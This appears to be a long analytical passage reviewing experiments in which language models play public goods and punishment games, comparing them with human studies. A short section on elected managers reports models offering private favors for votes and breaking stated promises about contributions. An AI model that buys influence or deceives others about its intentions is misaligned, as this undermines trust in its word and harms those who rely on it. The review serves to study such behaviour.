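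The simulation tests whether Llama can carry out a punishing strategy and whether such strategies spread under a fixed rule for imitation. Llama did carry them out reliably, but the simulation doesn't test whether it would punish without being told to. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), the models wrote their own strategies. The half of the players with the most resources survived each generation, and new players read the survivors' strategies before writing theirs. The option of costly punishment affected cooperation differently in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, so results for one model don't reliably predict results for another.

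### Cost, reluctance to harm or misreading

Cost might explain why some models hold back, because punishing only loses points when there are no later rounds. This fits the lower rates of the reasoning models, which probably compared the payoffs, and especially o1, which punished in 4 of 100 runs. But the other four reasoning models still paid to punish in 57 to 79 runs, even though the penalty could not have deterred their partner. *Outraged AI* (2025), which varied the price of punishing an unfair division between two other players, also concludes that models put emotion ahead of cost. Cost cannot explain why GPT-4o punished in only 13 runs either, because the same model gave away 100 points in nearly every public goods game and punishing cost 6.

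Most of the models in Li and Shirado's game punished readily, and GPT-4o gave up the same 6 points to remove 30 in 98 of 100 runs when the victim was somebody else. Companies train their models to be helpful and harmless, which might make a model avoid taking points from anyone, but a general reluctance to harm would have lowered both figures. GPT-4o may have learned to overlook a slight to itself while defending others, though Li and Shirado didn't test this. Some models do prefer rewarding givers to punishing free riders when the rules offer both.

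Teo's renaming of the sanction doesn't directly test the same idea, because he reports how much the players gave under each name, not how much they punished. A model that avoided harm should punish less when the prompt calls the sanction punishment.

Misreading the task most likely explains the antisocial punishment at 1.5B and 14B, because the slopes there are steepest in the first round, before anyone has a grievance. It is a weaker explanation at 7B, where the first-round slope has the opposite sign. It doesn't explain punishment by the larger models in lechmazur's tournament, whose messages show that they knew whom they were hurting and why. Their prompt ranked them against one another, which made a rich and generous player as useful a target as a free rider. Given that ranking, o1 tried to organize a joint attack on the leader, although it had almost never paid to punish a partner who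 kept everything.

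## Do models choose rules that allow punishment?

In every punishment experiment so far, the experimenter decided whether players could punish. A group could also decide this itself, and members who plan to free-ride have the most reason to oppose allowing punishment.

In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let 84 people choose whether to play under rules that allowed punishment. They played in sets of 12 for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player joined either a sanctioning group, whose members could reward and punish one another, or a sanction-free group. Each player received 20 tokens and gave any number of them to their own group's pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided among that group's members. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could spend on rewarding or punishing others in their group. Each token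 spent either gave the other player one token or took three away.

If all players cared only about tokens, nobody would pay to reward or punish, so the two groups would work the same way. Everyone would give nothing and earn 40 tokens a round, compared with 52 if everyone gave everything. A selfish player therefore has a reason to prefer one group only if they expect members of the sanctioning group to reward or punish.

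Players were reluctant to join the sanctioning group at first, but in the last round 93 per cent chose it, and its members gave 19.3 tokens on average, against 3.2 in the other group. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries. The result met all their criteria in five of the seven labs. In Oxford, only 64 per cent chose the sanctioning group in the last round. In Valencia, 92 per cent did, but the group's members gave just 10.7 tokens.

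### The same choice for seven copies of a model

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave language models from 2024 and early 2025 this choice. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with the same endowments, multiplier and prices as in the 2006 experiment. The prompt didn't give the models a goal, but each copy's record of its past rounds included its rank. Each copy also saw an anonymous list of what everyone in both groups had done. The labels changed every round, so a copy couldn't take revenge on a particular player.

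| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round | Estimated loss to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2006 | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.88 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
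| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.57 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.24 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 3.4 |

The last column is an estimate based on the published averages. Each token contributed adds 0.6 to the players' total earnings, and a reward only moves a token from one player to another. Without punishment, players would therefore earn 40 plus 0.6 times their average contribution. GPT-4o, which never punished, earned almost exactly that. Each punishment token destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, so any shortfall should come from punishment.

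Llama 3.3 70B comes closest to the people in the 2006 experiment, and the comparison probably understates how quickly it got there. The human average of 18.3 tokens is unlikely to include the early rounds, while Llama's 18.71 covers all 15, including an opening round in which at least one copy gave only 10. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues mark 92.9 per cent as a final-period figure but leave the 18.3 unmarked, which makes it look like an average for the whole game. By Lo Iacono and colleagues' figures, however, the 84 people gave an average of about 18.1 tokens in the last round, counting both groups. Human results also vary, and the o3-mini groups at medium effort, which all chose sanctions and gave about 11 tokens, look much like the players in Valencia.

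Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cooperate less, and the five reasoning configurations had the five lowest average contributions. But o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning effort, from 9.28 tokens at low effort to 11.07 at medium and 12.57 at high. Its earnings fell as effort rose because players punished more. In a single run at high effort, copies of the model earned 37 tokens a round, less than if nobody had given or punished. All the reasoning models were made by OpenAI, so the experiment can't show whether other companies' reasoning models would behave similarly.

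Every version of the game also included a sanctioning group. Llama might have given nearly as much if sanctions had not been possible, as GPT-4o did in Li and Shirado's single rounds, so the table doesn't show that choosing sanctions increased contributions.

### Who received the second 20 tokens

The wording of the experiment suggests that only the sanctioning group received the second 20 tokens. The main prompt labels the second stage as open only to that group, and an alternative prompt offers the extra tokens to players who join it. If so, even a selfish player should join the sanctioning group.

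The payoffs show that both groups received the 20 second-stage tokens, as in 2006. In the published example of a game record, a member of the sanction-free group has a second-stage payoff of 20. Copies of o1-mini spent 72 per cent of their rounds in the sanction-free group and earned an average of 39.8 tokens a round. They could have earned at most about 29 if those rounds had paid 20 tokens less.

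In the first round, a copy had no record to learn this from and could reasonably have read the rules as offering a bonus for joining. From the second round on, copies could see other players' earnings, which corrected that misreading. It could therefore explain some of the early preference for sanctions, but not why Llama, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o stayed.

### Four patterns over the rounds

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four patterns. In one, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.3 70B gave more over time. The researchers say these models supported sanctions almost unanimously, but GPT-4o Mini chose the sanctioning group in only 59 per cent of its decisions.

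The copies of o1-mini moved towards giving nothing, whereas the people in the 2006 experiment moved towards the group that punished. In the published example, one copy joined the sanctioning group in the first round to encourage others to give, and gave 10 tokens. Other members punished it, and it later recorded a payoff of about −10.7 tokens. It then moved to the sanction-free group and gave nothing. Harsh early punishment can therefore empty a sanctioning group when players are free to leave, which could not happen in Teo's games or in lechmazur's tournament.

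At low and medium effort, o3-mini hardly changed what it gave, and its groups tended to accept or reject sanctions together. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call the remaining pattern unstable. It covers o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, whose contributions swung up and down. Because of their cost, only these configurations played a single run. Averaging five runs smooths out swings that happen at different times, so other models might look just as unstable in a single run.

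When copies split between the groups, the return on giving also changes. For each token it gives, a player gets back 1.6 divided by the size of its group, which is 0.23 tokens in a group of seven, 0.8 in a pair and 1.6 when alone. One copy of o1-preview noticed this and planned to give all 20 tokens if it was the only member of the sanctioning group, since it would receive 32 back. In the human version, a player alone in a group couldn't contribute. An average contribution from copies that kept changing groups therefore combines contributions made at different rates of return.

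### What the models wrote about their choices

Each copy wrote a reason for every decision. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o assign each text to one or more of 15 categories, such as cooperation, payoff maximization, risk aversion and free riding.

When deciding how much to give, the increasingly cooperative models appealed to cooperation in 91.5 per cent of their texts, compared with 28.1 per cent for o1-mini. Equilibrium play came up in 35.9 per cent of o1-mini's texts and free riding in 28.3 per cent, compared with 3.6 and 0.1 per cent for the cooperative models.

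The researchers describe this as a contrast between pro-social and self-interested reasoning, but the cooperative models wrote about their earnings too. They gave economic reasons in 86.4 per cent of their texts on contributions, compared with 92.0 per cent for o1-mini. One copy of Llama gave all 20 tokens and wrote that this would maximize the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, a player gets back only 4.6 of those 20 tokens. The gift could still pay off if it led others to give or reward more, which the copy also mentioned. The categories don't distinguish between planning ahead and misjudging the payoffs.

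A written reason may also not match the decision that follows. In a late round, one copy of o1-preview wrote that it would give 20 tokens and then gave 10. Writing reasons before choosing didn't by itself prevent giving, since all the models did it, including the ones that cooperated most. GPT-4o gave 13.7 tokens on average here, although writing out a few steps first had sharply reduced its giving in Li and Shirado's single rounds.

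### Changing the rules for Llama and o1-mini

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues checked whether the results depended on the settings by changing one feature at a time for Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini, with one run per change.

| Change | Llama 3.3 70B: share of endowment given | o1-mini: share of endowment given |
|---|---|---|
| None (five runs) | 93.5% | 26.9% |
| Multiplier of 1.2 | 93.7% | 19.8% |
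| Multiplier of 2.5 | 94.0% | 7.1% |
| Punishment removes 1 token instead of 3 | 94.0% | 30.7% |
| Punishment costs 3 tokens instead of 1 | 92.3% | 16.7% |
| Endowment of 10 | 94.7% | 49.6% |
| Endowment of 40 | 85.8% | 15.1% |

As the researchers say, the gap between the models persisted through every change. But Llama's consistency also suggests that it wasn't responding much to the incentives. It contributed the same amount whether giving one token cost it 0.83 tokens, at the lowest multiplier, or 0.64, at the highest. Its contributions also didn't change when punishment was a third as strong, so Llama probably wasn't giving because of the threat of punishment.

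The result for o1-mini at a multiplier of 2.5 is odd, because people usually give more when the return is higher. It could be due to chance, since there was only one run. The counts of free riders are hard to compare across endowments, because the cut-off stayed at 5 tokens, which is half of an endowment of 10 but an eighth of an endowment of 40.

An alternative prompt described the game as a community project and renamed the two groups "independent" and "accountable". Llama contributed as much as it did with the original prompt. The share of o1-mini's decisions that counted as free riding fell from 69 to 46 per cent, though this result also rests on one run.

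### Rewards against punishments

People in the 2006 study used 1.66 punishments for every reward, while the models used between 0.00 and 0.88. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that all the models strongly preferred rewards, and they question whether models understand deterrence.

That description fits Llama, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, but o3-mini at high effort punished almost as often as it rewarded. Each punishment removes three tokens from its target, while each reward adds one. A model that punishes more than a third as often as it rewards therefore takes away more tokens than it gives, as four of the nine configurations did.

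Rewards appeal to a group because they destroy nothing. If seven players each spend 18 tokens rewarding the others equally, each also receives 18. Llama's groups may have done almost this. If the published ratio counts tokens, their estimated loss to punishment implies that a copy of Llama gave out about one punishment token and 18 reward tokens in a typical round.

Such exchanges give players a reason to contribute only if the rewards depend on what each player gave. With seven players, a player loses 0.77 tokens by giving one, so each extra token given has to bring in at least 0.77 more tokens of reward to be worthwhile. Punishment makes giving worthwhile if each extra token given spares the player at least 0.26 punishment tokens.

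Punishment is also cheaper to sustain than rewards. A free rider among six full givers gains 15.4 tokens, and the six can cancel that gain by spending one token each. If the threat works, they spend nothing in later rounds. Rewards that cancel the same gain have to pay each giver 15.4 tokens every round. Rewards also allow second-order free riding, because a player can collect them and keep its own second endowment.

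Llama's replies suggest that it was tying its rewards less closely to how much players gave. One copy planned to reward everyone equally, which is harmless when everyone gives 20 tokens. By the last round, it was considering favoring players who had received fewer rewards earlier, which would even out earnings but wouldn't encourage anyone to give.

The ratio can't show that Llama would fail to punish a free rider, because no copy of Llama gave 5 tokens or fewer in the main experiment. In the 2006 study, many people gave little at first, and others punished them. Adding one scripted free rider to each of Llama's groups would show whether the copies punish it, stop rewarding it or keep rewarding everyone. The evidence on GPT-4o is stronger because its contributions varied more. It never used punishment here, and it rarely paid to punish a selfish partner in Li and Shirado's game.

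### When models write the rules themselves

Joining a group that already has sanctions is simpler than proposing them. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) had six copies of GPT-OSS-120B play 40 rounds with 10 tokens a round and a multiplier of 1.5. Players could spend one token to remove three from someone else. Every ten rounds, a simulated overseer eliminated the player with the least wealth.

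In some runs, the players could propose rules every ten rounds and adopt them by majority vote, with no discussion in between. In other runs, they received fixed rules from an evolutionary search, in which a model wrote sets of rules, a program tested them in simulated games, and the model revised the more successful sets, for 30 iterations. A third set of runs had no rules beyond those of the game.

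The search produced three rules for the public goods game. Players had to give 10 tokens every round, announce that they would do so, and spend one token to punish a player who had given less. The groups that wrote their own rules never adopted a punishment rule like this in 30 runs. Ten of those runs were public goods games, and the rest were a trading game and a game on a grid. Niranjani and colleagues state that no player proposed such a rule, and argue that a self-governing group is reluctant to write sanctions against its own members.

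Their evidence doesn't quite support this. They searched for keywords in the rules in force at the end of each run, so they would have missed a proposal that lost the vote. The same search found that 29 of the 30 groups had adopted penalties of another kind, such as reducing the share of anyone who contributed too little. These groups were willing to penalize their members, but they expected an authority to apply the penalties automatically. The simulation had no such authority, so players could ignore the penalties.

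The search's prompts also gave more encouragement to consider punishment. One stated the cost of punishing, and another asked a model to judge whether the rules used punishment strategically. The published prompt for proposing rules doesn't mention that players can punish one another, although the prompt for playing the game does.

Groups with the evolved rules did much better in the public goods game. Niranjani and colleagues measure average wealth as a share of what full giving would earn. Because eliminated players stop earning, the highest possible value is 0.75, and a group that never gives or punishes gets 0.5. Groups scored 0.744 with the evolved rules, 0.557 with the players' own rules and 0.479 with no rules.

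The researchers attribute much of this advantage to punishment. But groups so close to the maximum can hardly have punished anyone, and the evolved rules also ordered every player to give 10 tokens. Testing that order without the punishment rule would show which of the two mattered.

It is unclear how much the other groups punished. Niranjani and colleagues report that punishment spending was zero in every public goods run. But with a multiplier of 1, giving doesn't change the total number of tokens, and groups without rules still ended with about 13 per cent fewer tokens than expected after accounting for the overseer's eliminations. Punishment could have destroyed the missing tokens without being counted in the score, or players could have lost them in some other way, such as by missing turns.

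The evolved rules lowered scores when the game changed. At a multiplier of 0.75, each token given shrinks the group's wealth, but the rules still required players to give everything. These groups scored 0.477 on the researchers' overall measure, against 0.513 for groups with no rules and 0.536 for groups that wrote their own. Groups that wrote their own rules scored higher than groups with no rules at each of the three multipliers, so their rules helped somewhat even without enforceable punishment.

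### Rules that move points instead of destroying them

A group that wants to stop free riding has alternatives to punishment. Besides the single rounds in which newer models almost never cooperated, Tewolde and colleagues tested four changes to the rules:

- Repetition: the same players meet again and again, without knowing which round will be the last.
- Reputation: players meet new partners each round and see how those partners have behaved.
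- Mediation: a player can let a neutral program choose for them, and everyone knows the program's plan in advance.
- Contracts: players can agree on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

A mediator can solve their three-player public goods game, in which each player has one point and gets back half a point for every point anyone gives. Suppose the mediator gives all three points if every player delegates to it, and otherwise lets those who delegated keep theirs. If the other two delegate, a player earns 1.5 points by delegating and 1 point by refusing and keeping the point. If either of the others refuses, delegating earns the same as keeping the point. So even a selfish player never does worse by delegating, and sometimes does better.

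A contract can do the same by making a player who keeps their point transfer 0.6 points to the other two. A player gains only 0.5 points by keeping it, so the transfer makes giving the better choice. Unlike punishment, the contract only moves points between players, and no transfer is needed if everyone gives.

Tewolde and colleagues show that, in theory, each of the four changes can support full cooperation among selfish players. In practice, the models cooperated most under contracts and mediators. Under repetition, cooperation fell sharply when partners changed. Simulated competition, which made models with higher payoffs more common, increased cooperation under these rules but favours selfish players in the plain games. The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs, as expected from the instruction to maximize points.

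Reputation can bring back second-order free riding in a different form, because a player who cooperates with everyone, including known free riders, leaves others to refuse them. Players' records must include whom they refused as well as how often. Otherwise, a player who refused to help a free rider will look like a free rider too.

### Managers, wages and elections

Groups can also give one member the power to punish. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. Five players had 20 tokens a round for 20 rounds, with a multiplier of 1.6. One player could act as manager, see what everyone gave, and spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each token spent lowered or raised the target's earnings by three, so each token spent on rewards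 gave the group a net gain of two, unlike in the 2006 game.

In all the manager experiments, the manager automatically had the power to punish. Players voted on who would be manager, but never on whether the manager should have that power.

Seyedin and colleagues report that adding a manager raised the share of decisions in which copies of Grok gave something from 16 to 100 per cent. However, only the groups with a manager could send messages. In a separate experiment without managers, messages alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5 to 95 per cent. They raised Qwen's to 62 per cent, within the 56 to 76 per cent it reached with a manager. Messages therefore explain most of the apparent effect of enforcement.

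The comparison between mixed groups is cleaner because all of them could talk. With an elected manager, groups of five different models contributed something in 99 to 100 per cent of decisions. Without a manager, the rate was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in the groups that included Qwen and half a point lower in the one group that didn't. A manager seems to matter when a group has persistent free riders.

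All these rates count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so they show little about how much players gave. Claude's rate was 100 per cent even though it gave exactly half its endowment. Each setting had at most five runs, and the results were sometimes unstable. Without messages or a manager, Gemini cooperated 96 per cent of the time in one experiment and 55.5 per cent in another.

Generosity did not make a model a good manager. Groups earned the most with Claude as manager. Grok also did well, mainly by punishing. GPT-4o ranked fifth of the six and rarely used its budgets.

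Paying the manager 5 tokens a round encouraged vote-buying. Every model except GPT-4o privately offered favors for votes when the manager was paid, but only Claude and Qwen did when the manager was unpaid. The players kept only 18 per cent of the deals that the researchers could trace. Hiding who had punished whom made some models slightly less honest about how much they would give. The share of GPT-4o's messages in which it broke its word rose from zero when punishments were public to 2.4 per cent when they were anonymous, while Qwen's share was about 21 per cent in both cases.

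Groups of identical models kept their manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 44 of 48. Seyedin and colleagues explain that managers survived because the votes against them were split among several challengers, and the candidate with the most votes won. That can't be the whole reason. If all five players had voted for themselves, they would have tied, and a random draw would usually have removed the manager, so at least some of the others must have voted for the incumbent. A run-off between the two leading candidates would show whether a majority wanted to keep the manager or couldn't agree on a replacement.

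## Will models pay to punish a wrong done to someone else?

In most of the punishment games so far, the punisher had lost something because of the player they punished, so they might have paid to get revenge or to get more out of the same partner later. A third-party game removes both motives. One player wrongs another, and a bystander who lost nothing and won't meet either of them again can pay to reduce the wrongdoer's earnings. A bystander who pays probably thinks the wrongdoer broke a rule that applies to everyone.

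*Third-Party Punishment and Social Norms* (Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, 2004) provides the human benchmark. In one game, a player with 100 points could give up to 50 to a partner who had none. A bystander with 50 points could then pay one point for every three removed from the first player. For each possible gift below 50, about 60 per cent of the 22 bystanders punished. When the first player gave nothing, bystanders spent 14 points on average, which removed 42 and left that player with 58, still more than the 50 left by an equal split. In a prisoner's dilemma, up to about 60 per cent of bystanders punished a breach of cooperation.

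Fehr and Fischbacher also let victims punish, and victims punished much more strongly than bystanders did. Bystanders may also have punished to narrow the gap between themselves and a player who kept most of the 100 points, since they held less than that player.

### Ten models as bystanders

Li and Shirado included a third-party game in their tests of ten models. The model and two other participants, B and C, each start with 100 points. B takes points from C, so C loses 50 and B gains 30. The model can then give up 6 points to remove 30 from B, or do nothing. The prompt left it uncertain whether the participants would interact again, so a model might also have given up points to deter B from taking again.

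| Models (direct answer / long chain of thought) | Paid to punish for someone else, out of 100 runs | Difference from punishing for itself |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 98 / 59 | +85 / +55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100 / 81 | 0 / +7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 95 / 100 | +5 / +21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 97 / 100 | +5 / +26 |
| Qwen3-30B / with extended thinking | 100 / 59 | +4 / +2 |

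Reasoning lowered third-party punishment by 39 runs in OpenAI's pair, 19 in Google's and 41 in Qwen's. The reasoning model punished in 5 more runs in the DeepSeek pair and 3 more in the Claude pair, and Claude's gap could easily be chance. Without reasoning, V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet already punished in at least 95 runs, so the rate had almost no room to rise. It is safer to conclude that reasoning made no large difference in these two families.

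Seven of the ten models punished in 95 runs or more, so the game can't distinguish between them. It also has no control version in which B left C alone. Punishing was again Option A, so a model that favours the first option would punish often even if it didn't object to what B did.

Every model punished at least as often for a wrong done to someone else as for one done to itself, whereas Fehr and Fischbacher found that people punish more when they are the victim. For six of the ten models, the difference is zero or small enough to be chance. It is clear for R1, Claude with extended thinking, o1 and GPT-4o, and clearest for GPT-4o, which paid to punish in 98 runs as a bystander and 13 as the victim.

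### Why might GPT-4o defend others and not itself?

Neither the exchange rate nor a dislike of being behind explains GPT-4o's behaviour. In both games, it can give up 6 points to take 30 from the player it punishes, which narrows the gap between them by 24 points. As the victim, it trails its partner by 150 points and can cut that to 126. As a bystander, it trails B by 30 points and can cut that to 6.

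GPT-4o's answers in the ultimatum game give a rough estimate of how much weight it should put on that gap. The lowest offer it accepted averaged 10 points, which left it 80 points behind its partner. If 10 points only just make up for being 80 behind, each point of the partner's lead counts as much as a loss of 0.125 points for GPT-4o. Closing a gap of 24 points is then worth 3 points, half of what punishing costs, so GPT-4o should do nothing in either game.

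In the bystander game, GPT-4o also leads C, and its payment cuts that lead from 50 points to 44. To make up the missing 3 points, GPT-4o would have to mind each point of its lead as much as losing half a point. A player would have to mind its lead at least that much to split 100 points equally in the dictator game, as GPT-4o did in 99 per cent of runs. So a player who minds being ahead much more than being behind could punish on C's behalf but not its own. The calculation is rough because GPT-4o's lowest acceptable offers varied widely, and paying 6 points partly to be closer to the victim is an odd motive. A simple test would be to start C with more points, which should weaken the motive.

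The two prompts also tell quite different stories, and any of these differences could matter:

- B takes points from C, while the partner in the other game only fails to give. People often judge a harmful act more harshly than a failure to help.
- B's theft shrinks the three players' total from 300 points to 280. In the two-player game, GPT-4o's gift raises the total from 200 to 250, even though the partner gets all of the benefit.
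- The fine takes B from 130 points back to the starting 100, which undoes the gain exactly. The partner in the other game still has 170 after the fine.
- The victim's prompt announces a "penalty phase" in which both players choose at the same time, so the partner could fine GPT-4o too. B has no such power.
- The victim's prompt calls the other player a "partner" or "counterpart", and the bystander's prompt calls the wrongdoer "Participant B".
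- The bystander's prompt describes C as passive, which may make C seem more in need of defending.

Fehr and Fischbacher could attribute their gap to the punisher's role because they compared victims and bystanders in the same kind of game. Li and Shirado changed both the role and the story. A fair comparison would keep the bystander prompt but have B take the points from the model itself. Until somebody runs it, the victim's identity is only one possible reason for the difference between GPT-4o's 98 and 13 under the two prompts.

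### When the price and the unfairness vary

Li and Shirado used one offence and one price. *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied both across 60 decisions. In each decision, one simulated player divides $30 with another, and a bystander can either accept the division and receive $10 or pay part of that $10 to wipe out the divider's earnings. The recipient keeps the same amount either way. Zhou and colleagues gave each simulated bystander a personality and personal details, and had 54 people do the same task.

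GPT-4o punished unfair divisions but not fair ones, which partly answers the doubt about Li and Shirado's game. GPT-3.5 behaved similarly, and both models punished very unfair divisions more often than people did. DeepSeek-V3 punished unfair divisions at almost any price. Llama 3 8B punished often but distinguished less between fair and unfair divisions, and Qwen 2.5 7B rarely punished at all. People punished less as the division became fairer or the price of punishing rose.

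*Outraged AI* used nearly the same game on a much larger scale, with GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers recruited 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults, who also filled in questionnaires on traits such as sensitivity to injustice and emotional reactivity. Each model then played the game as 1,017 simulated bystanders, each with the age, gender and questionnaire scores of one participant.

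The 30 points were divided in six ways, from 15:15 to 20:10, and punishing cost the bystander between 0 and 9 of their 10 points. Each division came up once with each of the ten prices, so punishing was free in a tenth of the decisions. For people, each point was worth 0.01 yuan, so punishing never cost more than 0.09 yuan, but they still punished less as the price rose. An increase of about 3 points in the price reduced the odds that a person would punish by 55 per cent.

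All four models punished far more often than people did. At an average division and price, the odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for R1. DeepSeek-V3 punished so consistently that its estimate is too large to interpret. The models' rates jumped between the 15:15 and 16:14 divisions and then stayed level, while people's rose as the division became more unfair.

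Punishing a 16:14 division is harsh, because it leaves the divider with nothing and the recipient with 14 points. The models could only impose this penalty or none, whereas Fehr and Fischbacher's bystanders could match the fine to the offence. But people given the same two options usually let small differences pass.

The 54 people in one study punished about as often as the GPT models on average, while the 1,017 in the other punished much less than any of the four models. GPT-3.5 was one of the most human-like models in Zhou and colleagues' results, but in *Outraged AI* it was the least human-like and punished more as the price rose. The studies share an author and use similar instructions, so a small change in the prompt or the model version may be enough to reverse GPT-3.5's response to price.

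### Do models weigh emotion over cost?

*Outraged AI* collected emotion ratings twice in each decision, after the player saw the division and again after the choice. People clicked on a grid, and models wrote two numbers, one for valence, from −100 (very negative) to +100 (very positive), and one for arousal, or intensity, on the same scale. Models reported stronger negative emotion than people after unfair divisions, by 19 points for DeepSeek-V3 and up to 48 for R1.

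The researchers trained a program to predict each decision from the unfairness, the price, the valence and the arousal. They then used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the variables behind it, to calculate how strongly emotion and price moved each player towards punishing (positive) or away from it (negative).

| Player | Correlation of valence with punishing, unfair divisions | Influence of emotion | Influence of price |
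|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.19 | 0.19 | −0.29 |
| o3-mini | −0.73 | 0.57 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 | 0.56 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | 0.44 | −0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 | 0.08 | +0.14 |

According to the paper's title, language models put emotion ahead of cost, and the table supports this for three of the four models. The exception, GPT-3.5, was less influenced by emotion than people were. The reasoning models, o3-mini and R1, responded more to cost than the other two, which made them more like people.

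The measure of emotion is hard to separate from the unfairness of the division. Suppose a model reports a valence of −60 after every unfair division and +40 after every fair one, and punishes every unfair division. Valence and fairness would each predict its choices perfectly, and SHAP would split the importance between them. A model that simply follows a rule against unfair divisions would therefore look emotional. The correlations in the table exclude fair divisions and adjust for price, but apparently not for how unfair the division was.

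The simulated personalities could also explain the link between emotion and punishment. A prompt that describes someone as highly sensitive to injustice should make a model give more negative emotion ratings and punish more often, even if the ratings have no effect on the choice. The researchers found a pattern less like people's when they removed the personalities, but that comparison doesn't show whether the link remained.

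They also found that as the price of punishing rose, emotion explained less of people's punishment but more of the reasoning models' punishment. For o3-mini, the estimated effect that ran through emotion tripled between low and high prices. The researchers interpret this as emotion overriding cost. It may also be because o3-mini punished nearly every unfair division when punishing was cheap, which left few differences for emotion to explain until the price rose.

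### Can a reported emotion be a cause?

To test for a causal effect, the researchers also ran the experiment without asking about emotions, and both models and people punished less. They estimated that asking about emotions roughly doubled the odds of punishing for people and o3-mini, and multiplied them by about 5 for R1, 11 for DeepSeek-V3 and 170 for GPT-3.5.

The request therefore changes what models do, but this doesn't show that an emotion does. GPT-3.5 reacted most to the request, yet its reported feelings had the weakest link with its choices. If emotion caused the change, that link should have been strong. GPT-3.5 also reported negative feelings after fair divisions. Models may simply infer from the request that they are in a situation that people get angry about.

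As a control, the researchers had some human participants answer arithmetic questions on the same grid, and these participants punished less than those who reported emotions. The statistical test seems to treat each person's ten decisions as if they came from ten different people, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. The researchers report no arithmetic control for the models, so they can't rule out that writing any numbers before deciding would have raised the models' punishment.

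An association inherited from training text is enough to explain the effect they observed, although they argue that the experiment rules this out. A model trained on stories in which angry people punish would be more likely to write "punish" after writing down a strongly negative feeling.

The emotion rating a model writes could influence its decision as any other line of the prompt could, because the model produces the decision from text that includes the rating. An experimenter could check this by changing the rating, for example from −70 to +20, and asking for the decision again. Claiming that a state inside the model produces both the rating and the decision goes further, and testing it would require looking at the model's internal activity, which the researchers suggest for future work.

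### Disapproving without paying

A bystander can also disapprove of a player without spending anything, and disapproval matters if others treat people according to their reputations. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, studied which rules for judging players would keep cooperation stable. Three strangers play a public goods game in which each gives one unit or keeps it. Everyone has a known reputation, good or bad, which an observer updates after each game.

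Wei and colleagues searched 262,144 combinations of a judging rule and a strategy and found 128 that kept cooperation high even when the multiplier was only 1.1. In all 128, a player with a good reputation gives when both other players have good reputations, withholds when exactly one has a bad reputation, and keeps its good reputation despite withholding.

With a multiplier of 2, three players who all give gain 1 unit each. If one withholds and the other two still give, the free rider gains 1.33 units and the givers gain 0.33 each. If the other two also withhold, the free rider gains nothing. Free riders are rare in a cooperative population, so a group seldom contains two of them, and whether free riding is profitable depends on how the others respond to one. Unlike costly punishment, withholding also saves the punisher a third of a unit. But as in Tewolde and colleagues' reputation games,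 observers have to consider whom the player withheld from.

Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to approve or disapprove of each action in each combination of reputations, 50 times per case. When given only the rules, both models mostly approved of giving and disapproved of withholding, whatever the others' reputations. A player who refuses to give to a free rider would therefore get a bad reputation from such a judge.

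One longer prompt described rules that work in two-player games, and another explained that withholding can be acceptable if it deters exploitation. These prompts made the models more willing to approve of withholding, mostly when both other players were bad. When only one was bad, the models approved less than half the time. Wei and colleagues conclude that current models are too forgiving to protect cooperation when they judge reputations.

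The prompts may have contributed to this, because they used the neutral labels X and Y but described giving as voluntarily shouldering a personal burden for a shared outcome, which already sounds praiseworthy. The advice from two-player games is to approve of withholding from a bad player and disapprove of withholding from a good one. That advice also conflicts with itself in a group with both kinds of player, because withholding from the group means withholding from both.

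These judgments seem milder than the punishment in Li and Shirado's game, perhaps because withholding also harms the innocent player, whereas the fine affected only B. In a mixed group with a multiplier of 2, the good player loses two-thirds of a unit for each unit withheld. The models' approval rose most when both other players were bad, so that no innocent player lost anything. The comparison is loose because the models and the offences differ, and Wei and colleagues had no human judges.

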